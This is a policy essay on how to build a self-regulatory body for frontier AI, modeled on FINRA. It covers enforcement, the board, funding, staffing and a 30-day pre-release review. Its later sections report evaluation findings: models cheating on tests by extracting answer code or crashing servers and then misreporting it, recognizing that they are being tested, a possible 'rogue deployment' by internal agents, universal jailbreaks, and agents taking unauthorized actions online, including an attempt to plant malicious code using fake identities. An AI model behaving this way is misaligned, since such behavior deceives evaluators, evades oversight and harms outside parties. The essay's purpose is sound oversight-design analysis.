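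Each year FINRA calculates six measures of a firm's disciplinary history, most of them the number of incidents per registered broker, and compares them with thresholds for firms of similar size. If a firm reaches at least two thresholds, FINRA's staff check whether it poses a high risk. A firm that they judge to be high-risk for the first time has 30 business days to dismiss enough brokers to fall below the thresholds. If it doesn't dismiss them, it can try to persuade the staff that the label or the deposit is wrong, and then ask for a hearing.

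From June 2023, FINRA could label restricted firms on BrokerCheck, its public database. Nine months later it had labeled none, according to Miriam Rozen (2024), in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*. SLCG had searched the records of nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones. Kahn reported that SLCG counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label, using public information on customer complaints, regulatory cases and brokers who had come from expelled firms. FINRA told Rozen that its evaluation was "ongoing" and would not say whether it had identified any firms.

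Part of the explanation may be that the rule worked before FINRA had to label anyone. In 2022 firms received letters offering them the chance to dismiss brokers, and some did so, though Egan and colleagues found that many dismissed brokers move to another firm. SLCG's count was also based on public records and could not fully reproduce the staff's later judgments about risk.

FINRA has since used the rule, with mixed results. In February 2026 it designated Reid & Rudiger, a New York firm with nine brokers, and ordered a deposit of $133,000. A hearing officer approved both decisions on June 29 in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026). FINRA had already expelled the firm for excessive trading in customers' accounts, as InvestmentNews' *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (2026) reported on June 17. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan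 Capital Securities, LLC* (2026), the staff sought $1,851,000 from a firm with 110 registered people that had already used its one chance to cut staff. On July 14 the hearing officer told the staff to reconsider. The Spartan decision shows that FINRA's hearing officers do not automatically approve what its staff propose. However, an AI SRO that took this long to act on a risky developer would be of little use.

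#### Fines and who pays them

Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that FINRA's fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a fine periodically than to comply. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the brokerages that fund it.

FINRA's 2025 totals are a weaker answer to this criticism than they first appear. Fines, compensation and repaid profits rose 77 percent to $154 million, according to an Eversheds Sutherland analysis reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026), but fines would have fallen 15 percent without one very large fine, according to PLANADVISER's *FINRA Had Fewer Cases, More Settlement Money in 2025*. Eversheds put fines at $59 million in 2024 and $75 million in 2025, so that fine must have been about $25 million, or a third of all fines that year.

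Small firms complain that FINRA goes after them because they cannot afford to fight. It brought 103 formal actions against them in 2025, 27 percent more than the year before, while its total number of cases fell, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*. In FINRA's analysis for 2019, 40 small firms and five midsize ones met the first test of its rule on restricted firms, and no large ones did. Small firms may break the rules more often. If they don't, FINRA's largest members have more influence over it than the rest, which is the kind of capture that startups fear from an AI SRO.

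FINRA responds that case counts and fines are poor measures of its work. In *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, an outside review that FINRA commissioned, Eckert and Paredes (2026) agreed that such statistics are imperfect. They praised the staff and recommended considering alternatives to formal cases where these would fix problems faster. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, welcomed the report and promised a public enforcement manual. The review does little to settle whether FINRA is too lenient, because Eckert and Paredes relied on dozens of meetings and their own judgment. They did not analyze FINRA's cases or say whether it should bring more of them.

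### From 3,184 members to about a dozen

An AI SRO might have a dozen members at most in its early years, against the 3,184 that ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported for FINRA in 2025, and that could make capture worse. FINRA can expel almost any firm with little effect on its income, but an AI SRO that depended on fees could lose much of its income by expelling Google or OpenAI. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organize around a shared interest more easily than large ones, and a dozen chief executives can agree on a position in one call. FINRA's thresholds for restricted firms also depend on having many firms of each size, so that it can see which ones are unusual. With only 12 developers to compare, an AI SRO could not tell whether a bad record was unusual.

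On the other hand, the regulator could know each company far better than FINRA does. FINRA has little more than one employee per member firm, while an AI SRO with 150 specialists and 12 members would have more than 12 specialists per member. Thomas adds that developers want their rivals scrutinized, and that each rule costs some companies more than others, so at least one member will usually favor enforcing a given rule.

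Rivalry helps much less when all the members want the same thing. If every leading model did badly on a test for deception, no developer would gain by insisting on a strict pass mark. A small membership should therefore make it easier to catch one company breaking a rule but harder to stop all of them from agreeing on a weak one, and the board is mainly responsible for preventing that.

### Choosing the board

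FINRA's board has 22 seats: ten for industry governors, 11 for public governors and one for the chief executive. (Thomas counts 12 public governors, apparently including the chief executive.) The current chair comes from the brokerage Raymond James. Public governors may have no material business relationship with a broker or an SRO, but past careers in the industry do not disqualify them. A former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired Morgan Stanley executive hold public seats.

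People like this understand the industry, but they may also share its outlook. Investors' lawyers raised concerns about five of the 13 public governors on an earlier, larger board, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds*. These lawyers represent customers against brokers, so they have their own interest in a tougher FINRA. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest slowly turn the board away from public priorities. An AI SRO should check its independent governors' investments and consulting work every year, not only when they join.

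#### Elected seats or one for each company

Thomas proposes that developers elect the industry governors instead of each holding a seat, and that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. If each of 12 developers had a seat, the board would need 14 or 15 independent governors, for a total of 26 or 27 members. With five elected industry governors, it would have 12 or 13. Thomas accepts that each founding company may have to be given a seat at first to win its support, but the statute should end this arrangement when membership passes a set number.

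With so few voters, seven companies that vote together could choose all five industry governors if a simple majority fills each seat. Such alliances are plausible because Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. FINRA limits this risk by reserving three of its seven elected seats for small firms, three for large ones and one for midsize ones. An AI SRO could reserve one seat for smaller developers and another for companies that publish open-weight models. The second seat would also provide the open-source representation Hassabis wants.

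#### Nomination and removal

FINRA's board appoints its own public governors from candidates put forward by a nominating committee. They serve three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row. Thomas wants staggered terms of more than four years and a stricter appointment process. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each candidate, who would then need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors.

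This would keep out anyone the companies thought hopelessly biased, but it would also give them a veto. On a board with five industry governors, three could reject every candidate known for being tough until the committee proposed someone milder, or leave seats empty and so erode the independent majority. The statute could prevent this by letting the independent governors fill a seat alone once it has been vacant for, say, 90 days.

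Under Thomas's proposal, only the board could remove a governor, so nobody outside could remove a board that had been captured. An AI supervisor should therefore have a limited power, like the SEC's, to remove individual governors for misconduct or neglect after a hearing, but not merely because it disliked how they voted. The supervisor should not appoint a majority of the board, because that could make the governors federal officers under the Appointments Clause.

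#### Scientists or overseers

Hassabis wants independent technical experts on the board. Thomas thinks governors need to understand AI but don't need to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The technical staff would write the rules and the enforcement staff would run tests and audits, so the board would mostly approve rules and decide disputes. Thomas wants people with judgment and political skill who are used to challenging executives, more like activist investors than eminent academics.

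Thomas is mostly right about the work. Eminent AI scientists also often have close ties to the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, spent ten years at Google. But a board without any scientists could not tell when its staff had chosen a poor test. Two or three independent governors who can read a technical report critically would probably be enough.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Seats for public interest groups are easy to combine with an independent majority. Giving allied governments seats would help the SRO's standards gain acceptance abroad, but their representatives could not see classified test results, and Congress might object to foreign officials voting on rules for American companies. Allied governments could instead advise without a vote.

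### Who should pay

The usual warning about industry funding comes from credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed.

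Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. It fits a single compulsory SRO less well, because a developer that disliked a result could not switch to another SRO. Companies would have to pressure the SRO through its budget instead. If the SRO used outside testers, the analogy would apply fully unless the SRO, rather than the companies, chose them. Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate fund that collects money from companies and assigns an evaluator to each. A company could object that its evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Several of these researchers work for AI evaluation organizations, which might benefit from such a fund, but the safeguard is sound.

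**Member fees** are the simplest source of funding, and would suit Hassabis's voluntary stage because they need no statute. They also give members the most leverage over the regulator, especially if a company can leave. A trust offers some protection. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for six years of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Oversight Board still needs Meta to add more money.

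Thomas prefers a **levy on companies that sell computing power**, which they would pass on to all their customers. Users of foreign and open-weight models on American servers would contribute too, and no single developer would provide most of the money. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also build AI models, so the levy would not fully separate the SRO's funding from the companies it regulates. The levy would also have to cover the computing power that companies supply to themselves, or a developer could avoid it by building its own data centers. Its main advantage is that no payer could withhold the money to punish the SRO for a decision.

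Public money would remove the companies' leverage but make the regulator dependent on Congress and the White House, which have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) very little money. Combining public and industry money can work, as it does at the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with funding from both the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. One committee oversees the institute's research and another reviews the results, and both are independent of the sponsors and of each other.

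Whatever its source of funding, the SRO will need reserves. FINRA (2026) reported net income of $252.8 million for 2025, of which $222.2 million came from investment returns. An AI SRO with a year's costs in reserve could survive a lawsuit over its levy or a sudden fall in spending on computing. But very large reserves can make a regulator hard to control. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, complained that FINRA sets its own salaries and budget and is not truly accountable to the public, the industry or the government, which is almost the opposite of the charge that brokers control it. Requiring the supervisor to approve the AI SRO's budget, as Thomas suggests, would address much of Mercatus's complaint.

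#### Separating standards from testing tools

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would use only non-industry money to fund decisions about what "safe" and "tested" mean, so that "no dollar generated by an AI company" influences the result. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would then run the evaluations. The three suggest pairing the RAND Corporation's national security expertise with the Center for Democracy & Technology's work on civil rights.

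Under this plan, companies could not pay for a lenient definition of safety, but they could still influence the standards by choosing which tests to fund, because a rule can only require a test that someone has built. If they funded excellent tools for measuring cyberattack skills and neglected tools for measuring deception, the deception standard would probably stay vague. The SRO should therefore decide which tools the industry's money funds.

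The plan also doesn't specify where the neutral funding would come from. It could come from Congress or a foundation, though a foundation with a large holding of Google or Microsoft shares would arguably fail the neutrality test. A computing levy would also fail a literal reading of the test, but if the levy were fixed by statute, companies would lose most of their power to cut off the money, which is the main threat to the regulator's independence.

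The proposal to tie funding to access would be most useful during a voluntary stage. Developers would commit to providing both money and access to their models, including internal ones, for several years, so that a company could not keep paying while quietly withdrawing its models from testing.

#### A worked budget

Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Suppose the SRO employs 150 such specialists and spends as much again on computing power for tests:

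150 × $1 million + $150 million = $300 million a year

If 12 members split a $300 million budget equally, each would pay $25 million, which Google could easily afford but a startup might not. If they paid according to revenue, a few giants would provide most of the budget. A levy avoids both problems, and its rate depends on how much spending it covers. The amounts in the first column are assumptions.

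| Annual spending on computing covered by the levy | Rate needed to raise $300 million |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.3% |
| $300 billion | 0.1% |
| $600 billion | 0.05% |

At the lowest rate, a company that spent $10 million a year on computing would pay $5,000. The budget leaves out lawyers, inspectors, hearing officers and secure buildings. Even if adding them doubled the total, the rate on $600 billion would be only 0.1 percent, and the SRO would cost about half as much as FINRA's planned operations for 2026.

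Public money for standards would be a small part of the total. If 20 of the 150 specialists wrote standards, their pay would come to $20 million. That is still twice what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026, so even the modest public share in the Council on Foreign Relations plan would require Congress to provide more money than it has been providing.

### Hiring people who can say no

High pay is one of Thomas's main arguments for a private body, since Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million. At the $350,000 that IFP estimated for a technical employee at CAISI, 150 specialists would cost $52.5 million a year. Paying them $1 million each to compete with the laboratories would cost the SRO almost $100 million more. That seems worth paying if it attracts people who can find flaws the developer missed, but salary alone may not be enough, because laboratories can also offer shares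 that might become far more valuable.

Thomas would give the SRO full-time staff who answer to its board, and borrow employees from member companies for the committees that draft rules. The borrowed employees would keep the SRO's knowledge current, but an engineer who expects to return to OpenAI in a year has a reason to favor a test that OpenAI's models pass. Borrowed staff should therefore advise on drafts without voting on them, and should never test a model or see a rival's confidential results.

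The same temptation affects permanent staff who hope to join a laboratory later. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want evaluation to become a stable profession, with scholarships for students who agree to work in it and rules on conflicts of interest. A waiting period before examiners could join a company they had tested would help. Congress would probably have to put it in the statute, because California, where many of the laboratories are, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor or customer. A long waiting period would put off good applicants, since only a few companies do this kind of work.

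Banning people who have worked for a laboratory would exclude many of the best candidates, and the White House's removal of Collin Burns from CAISI shows how easily past employment can be used against someone for political reasons. Owning shares is a more serious conflict of interest than having had a job at a laboratory. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping evaluators away from any company in which they or their immediate family own shares. That rule is too narrow for an industry with so few competitors, because an examiner who owned Anthropic shares could profit by delaying an OpenAI model. The SRO should therefore make its examiners sell all their shares in frontier developers, or keep them out of individual cases until they can.

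Thomas would also give the SRO allies inside the companies by having each developer name **safety officers**, who would form a committee that could contact the SRO's board directly. The SRO could require these officers to hold a license to approve important evaluations. An officer could lose the license for signing a false report, but could take it to another employer after refusing to sign one. But the companies would still pay the officers, so the license would offer little protection unless the statute also barred developers from firing them for reporting a problem.

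#### Security clearances

Some staff would need security clearances to run classified tests and to protect the results from spies. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get clearances, and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. The SRO could hire noncitizens for unclassified work, such as testing for deception, and save its cleared specialists for the most sensitive cyberattack and biology tests.

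Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a small group with security clearances within the intelligence agencies that would give the SRO's testers information about real threats but would not write the tests. They also want three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They warn that officials could otherwise classify more and more of the SRO's work.

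Security clearances would also give the president a way around the board's independence. The executive branch decides who gets one, and since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have generally refused to review those decisions on their merits. A president who could not dismiss an independent governor might still have officials revoke the governor's clearance. If the SRO's rules barred uncleared governors from cases involving classified tests, that governor would lose their vote on the most important models. The statute should let uncleared governors vote in such cases based on an unclassified summary.

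## Testing a model before release

People who want an AI SRO to "vet" models don't all mean the same thing. Google would start with auditors who check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, while Hassabis would have specialists test the model itself. An SRO needs to do both, because a company can follow its procedures and still build a dangerous model, and testing a model doesn't show whether the company protects it from theft.

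### Auditing the company and testing the model

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires biologists to test each new model and a named executive to approve its release. An auditor would ask for the test records and the signed approval, and might find that the company skipped a test or that the executive signed before the results came in. An auditor can also check things that no model test would reveal, such as who can copy the model's weights and what the company plans to do after a serious incident.

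Google proposes giving auditors standard sets of documents, partly to protect trade secrets, and letting the audited company address problems before the auditor finalizes the report. Standard documents would make companies easier to compare, but an auditor who saw only these might never learn that a researcher had emailed an objection to the release. Letting companies correct problems is sensible as long as the final report still records the problems.

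Gadinis makes a good case for this kind of audit. He argues that the leading developers already have safety frameworks and review committees, but no independent party checks whether the developers follow them. He would have auditors apply the same written standard to every company, so that none could pass by promising very little. Even then, a company could follow the standard exactly and still release a dangerous model if the required tests missed the danger.

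Testing a model gives more direct evidence of its abilities than the company's paperwork does. If the model breaks into a simulated bank network, testers know it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the testers may have given poor instructions or stopped too early.

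Testers also depend on information from the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An outside tester mostly has to take such answers on trust, but an auditor with access to the company's records could check them.

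Governments have been testing models for some time. CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model in November 2024, according to AISI's archive. This makes it hard to justify waiting for agreed technical standards before requiring audits of models, as Google would. An SRO could run imperfect tests from its first day and publish their limits, without yet using the scores to decide which models go on sale.

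### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

AISI's review of GPT-5 in 2025 is the clearest case in which outside testing improved a model. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release, according to CEPA, a think tank. But Gadinis notes that AISI later tested GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safety rules on many subjects.

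Safeguards have become harder to defeat. In December 2025, UKTN (2025) reported that AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours.

The government's review of GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 changed how the model was released, though perhaps not the model itself. TechSpot reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, had raised concerns. Quartz (2026) reported that officials were concerned about the model's skills in coding, biology and cybersecurity, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested the model during the limited preview. The general release came 13 days after the preview began. CAISI does not appear to have published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found a problem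 or whether OpenAI fixed one.

METR (2026) also tested Sol and published its results. It tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model can complete half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts:

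| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This is a reasonable way to reach an expert judgment but would be a poor basis for a legal limit. If a statute had set the limit at 50 hours, Sol's result would have depended on how METR treated the cheating.

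OpenAI also had a legal right to block any of METR's conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

METR had more freedom in an exercise from February 16 to March 16, 2026, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not yet have made it very hard to stop. The exercise was not tied to a release, so it covered internal models that a pre-release review would miss.

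The four companies could not veto METR's report, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing. METR also acknowledges that it needed to keep good relations with the companies, and that this affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted their redactions. An SRO with compulsory membership would have much less reason to avoid conflict with the companies.

Access remains voluntary in Britain too. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Testers may have to wait for the launch of models from companies outside these arrangements. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, when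 Moonshot was already offering the model to the public.

### A 30-day review

Hassabis would allow up to 30 days for a review but does not say how to divide them. The schedule below is one possibility and uses methods that existing testers have tried. Much of the work would have to overlap.

#### Days 1 to 3: submission

The developer gives the SRO access to the model it plans to release and to a second version without safeguards. METR received both for Sol, along with a setup guide and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while working on a task). The developer should also submit its own test results and a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The SRO can later use the fingerprint to check that the developer released the model it submitted.

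The SRO's staff then try to reproduce a few of the developer's results. If the model does much worse for them, they have probably set it up badly and could miss dangerous skills. The 30 days should not start until the setup works.

#### Days 4 to 10: automated tests

Automated tests run the model through large sets of tasks in coding, hacking, biology and chemistry. The model needs several attempts at each task, because it can fail once and succeed the next time. A second AI system reads the records of these attempts and flags anything odd for a person to check.

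This stage takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI said it used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack Sol's safeguards, according to Fortune, equivalent to about 970 chips running continuously for 30 days. An SRO could not repeat all of this for every model, so it would do better to check a sample of the developer's tests and use its remaining resources to run tests the developer had not run.

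#### Days 6 to 20: expert testing

Security specialists give the model a **cyber range**, a simulated network that it must break into over many steps. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. Biologists and chemists question the version without safeguards and judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. They need to notice confident but wrong answers, which an automated test could easily score as dangerous.

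Another team attacks the safeguards on the version that customers will use. The useful result is how much skilled work it takes to get past them, since AISI has always succeeded eventually. A safeguard that holds for several hours against experts will stop most amateurs, but not a determined government.

#### Days 11 to 20: deception and evasion

Testers give the model a difficult or impossible task with clear rules and check whether it breaks the rules. They then ask the model what it did and compare its answer with the record. Hassabis also wants models to produce reasoning that people can read, so that testers can look for signs of deception.

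The choice of scenario can greatly change a test's result. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0 percent of cases on a new test, compared with 48 percent for Sol without its usual safeguards. But on September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other people use. Both results could be correct because they come from different tests, and a regulator that saw only OpenAI's figure would have missed the behavior AISI found.

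#### Days 6 to 22: classified work

Some test questions are too dangerous to put on ordinary computers, so cleared staff at federal agencies and national laboratories would have to run those tests. CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies on others, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The voluntary framework that the White House finalized by August 4 covers models' hacking skills (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). An SRO would need a separate arrangement for classified biology tests.

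The agencies should send their findings to the SRO by a fixed date. Otherwise, one slow laboratory could delay the whole review or force the SRO to finish its report without the most important evidence.

#### Days 21 to 30: remedies, report and release terms

The developer now sees the findings and has about a week to fix what it can. The SRO then repeats the tests the model failed, along with some harmless requests to check that the fix has not made the model less useful. A week may be too short, since the Fable 5 case took 18 days to resolve. A serious problem first found on day 20 would probably make the developer miss its release date.

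The final report should give the uncertainty range for each score, the computing budget, and anything the testers could not examine. The developer should be able to correct factual errors and ask the SRO to remove trade secrets, but not change the conclusions. The report would also recommend terms of release, such as a particular safeguard or an early period in which only software companies can use the model, to repair their own products.

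#### After release

A review covers only the version of the model that was tested. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that one-time certification does not work for systems that keep changing. A certificate for Kimi K3, for example, would have provided little information about K3.1 Pro. Developers could run a short set of tests after any further training, and the SRO could begin a full review if the scores rose above a set level.

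Safeguards can also fail even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An SRO that had approved those safeguards in January would have needed to test them again.

The staff budgeted in the previous section could probably handle this work. If 12 members each submitted four models a year for 30-day reviews, about four reviews would be running at any time, each with fewer than 40 of the 150 specialists. That is a good-sized team, but it would also have to build new tests and repeat old ones. Two or three surprise releases in the same month could easily overload it.

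### What the scores can miss

#### Cheating

Sol was an extreme case of a common problem. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. The models searched the internet for answers, attacked computers outside the task, or probed the testing software for the solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1 percent.

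When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people review the records before it publishes a capability score. It warns that the review slows its work and could become impractical if companies release models faster, which is a serious concern for a regulator with a 30-day limit.

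CAISI has found similar behavior in its own tests. In late 2025, NIST reported that in at least 4.8 percent of the records from one internal hacking benchmark, the model had succeeded by cheating, crashing the target server instead of exploiting the flaw that the test was about. The score overstated the skill that CAISI wanted to measure. But crashing a hospital's server would also do harm, so testers should report the cheating as a finding as well as remove it from the score.

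#### The tester's effort

A model's score also depends on how many tokens the testers let it use on each task, and most tests limit this number. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in hacking tests. AISI then compared different budgets on seven benchmarks, and The Decoder reported that fixed limits consistently understated what the models could do. Newer models gained the most from larger budgets.

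Two models could score the same on a test with a low time limit even though one would do far better with more time. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) should raise the limit until the score stops improving. If it runs out of money first, it should report that the score was still rising, because a hostile government might be willing to spend much more than the SRO.

#### Models that recognize a test

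A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, or hide what it can do. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment. In another review of Sol, the research group Apollo found that the model mentioned being in a test of its behavior in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. These figures don't show whether Sol noticed fewer tests or only mentioned them less often.

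Making a test environment look ordinary is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its sealed environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite efforts to hide such clues. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, as METR did with GPT-5, but this works only if the reasoning includes such signs.

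METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehavior and the company had reported it. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether it had, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out. An SRO should therefore have a right to inspect the company's monitoring records as well as the model.

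#### Easy tests and familiar tests

Once every leading model solves nearly all of a test, it can no longer show which models are more dangerous. Hassabis proposes updating the tests perhaps every three months and replacing those that have become too easy. The new tests would need to be much harder, because the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own doubles every few months, according to AISI.

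Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a known test, which raises its score more than its general ability. On a safety test, the model might learn to refuse the familiar questions while still answering similar ones. Hassabis would have the Standards Body develop tests in consultation with the laboratories at first, and eventually write secret tests of its own. The voluntary stage would therefore use the tests that companies knew best, and its results would help determine whether the system was reliable enough to become mandatory. The body should keep at least some questions secret from the beginning.

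#### Rare failures

Suppose testers ask a model for dangerous help 300 times and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

About one in 20 models that fail on 1 percent of dangerous requests would get a perfect test result. After a perfect result, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. At a million uses a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 failures a day if every use were a dangerous request. If only one use in 10,000 were dangerous, the model would get 100 such requests a day and fail about once.

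As a rule of thumb, after a run of trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. They can run that many short questions by computer, but not that many simulated attacks that each take a model many hours.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking the same question in 300 slightly different ways gives much less information than asking 300 different questions. Criminals search for requests that work, and one who finds a reliable jailbreak can reuse it and share it. For this kind of risk, the expert team's attempt to break the safeguards matters more than the average failure rate.

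### Setting a pass mark

The SRO could base a pass mark on **uplift**, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already get elsewhere. In an uplift study, one group uses the model to attempt a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one, and another group attempts the same task with only the internet. According to NIST, CAISI was asking for comments on draft guidance for such studies until February 22, 2027.

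Suppose the rule allows a model to raise the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 10 succeed with the internet alone and 16 succeed with the model. The measured uplift is 6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3 to 15. The model passes if the SRO uses the measured figure and fails if the whole interval must be below 10. For the most dangerous skills, the developer should probably have to show that the upper end of the interval is within the limit. Narrowing the interval to about 3 points either side would take nearly 1,000 people in each group, which would be very hard to arrange within 30 days. The SRO would often have to rely on quicker tests and use uplift studies to check whether those tests predicted real risk.

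Another option is a fixed list of things a model must not be able to do. OpenAI uses such a threshold for hacking. Fortune reported that Sol found the beginnings of an exploit in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI judged the model to be below its "Critical" level. A rule like this is easy to explain, but the result may depend on when the testers stop. With ten times the computing budget, Sol might have finished the exploit. The rule should therefore specify the computing budget and set the limit with a margin below the point of real danger.

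A regulator that judged models only by ability would make some wrong decisions about release. Suppose three companies each have a model that solves 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks. One offers its model to 50 security firms, another sells access to anyone who wants it, with safeguards in place, and the third publishes the weights. The scores are identical, but the third release is much riskier because users can remove the safeguards and the model can't be withdrawn. The first release, which resembles Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5, might make the public safer if the firms use the model to repair software before criminals have anything comparable.

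Scores also leave out how a model behaves. AISI points out that two models with similar pass rates can differ in safety, for instance if one takes more disruptive actions or misreports its progress.

The SRO could deal with these differences by requiring a safety case, which AISI describes as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The developer would explain why its model was safe for the planned customers with the planned safeguards, and the testers would look for mistakes in the argument. A model that scored high on a dangerous skill would need a stronger case, but its release would not be blocked automatically. This would leave more to the SRO's judgment than a cutoff score would, so companies would have more to dispute, but relying on a cutoff alone would often lead to the wrong decision.

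### Keeping models and findings secure

A testing body would have early access to every leading laboratory's models and a list of their weaknesses. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect such a body to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a stolen report on a jailbreak could help attackers until the developer fixed the problem.

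The safest way to protect the weights is to leave them with the developer and test the model over a secure connection, as METR did with Sol. But the developer's servers then receive every test question, so the tests are hard to keep secret. The SRO could forbid the developer to store or read the questions, and have auditors check. For its most sensitive tests, it could run the model in a secure building that neither the developer nor the SRO controlled alone. The British defense think tank RUSI (2026) uses an "access–risk matrix" to list the security risks that each kind of access creates. The SRO could use a similar matrix to give testers only the access each test requires.

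The models themselves are also a security risk. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

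AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, and the test conditions were unusual. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task seem impossible. But testers need conditions like these to learn what a model can do at its most dangerous. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked, so AISI's security team noticed the problem only on July 28, when it saw unusual data leaving AISI's systems. The team then stopped every run within an hour.

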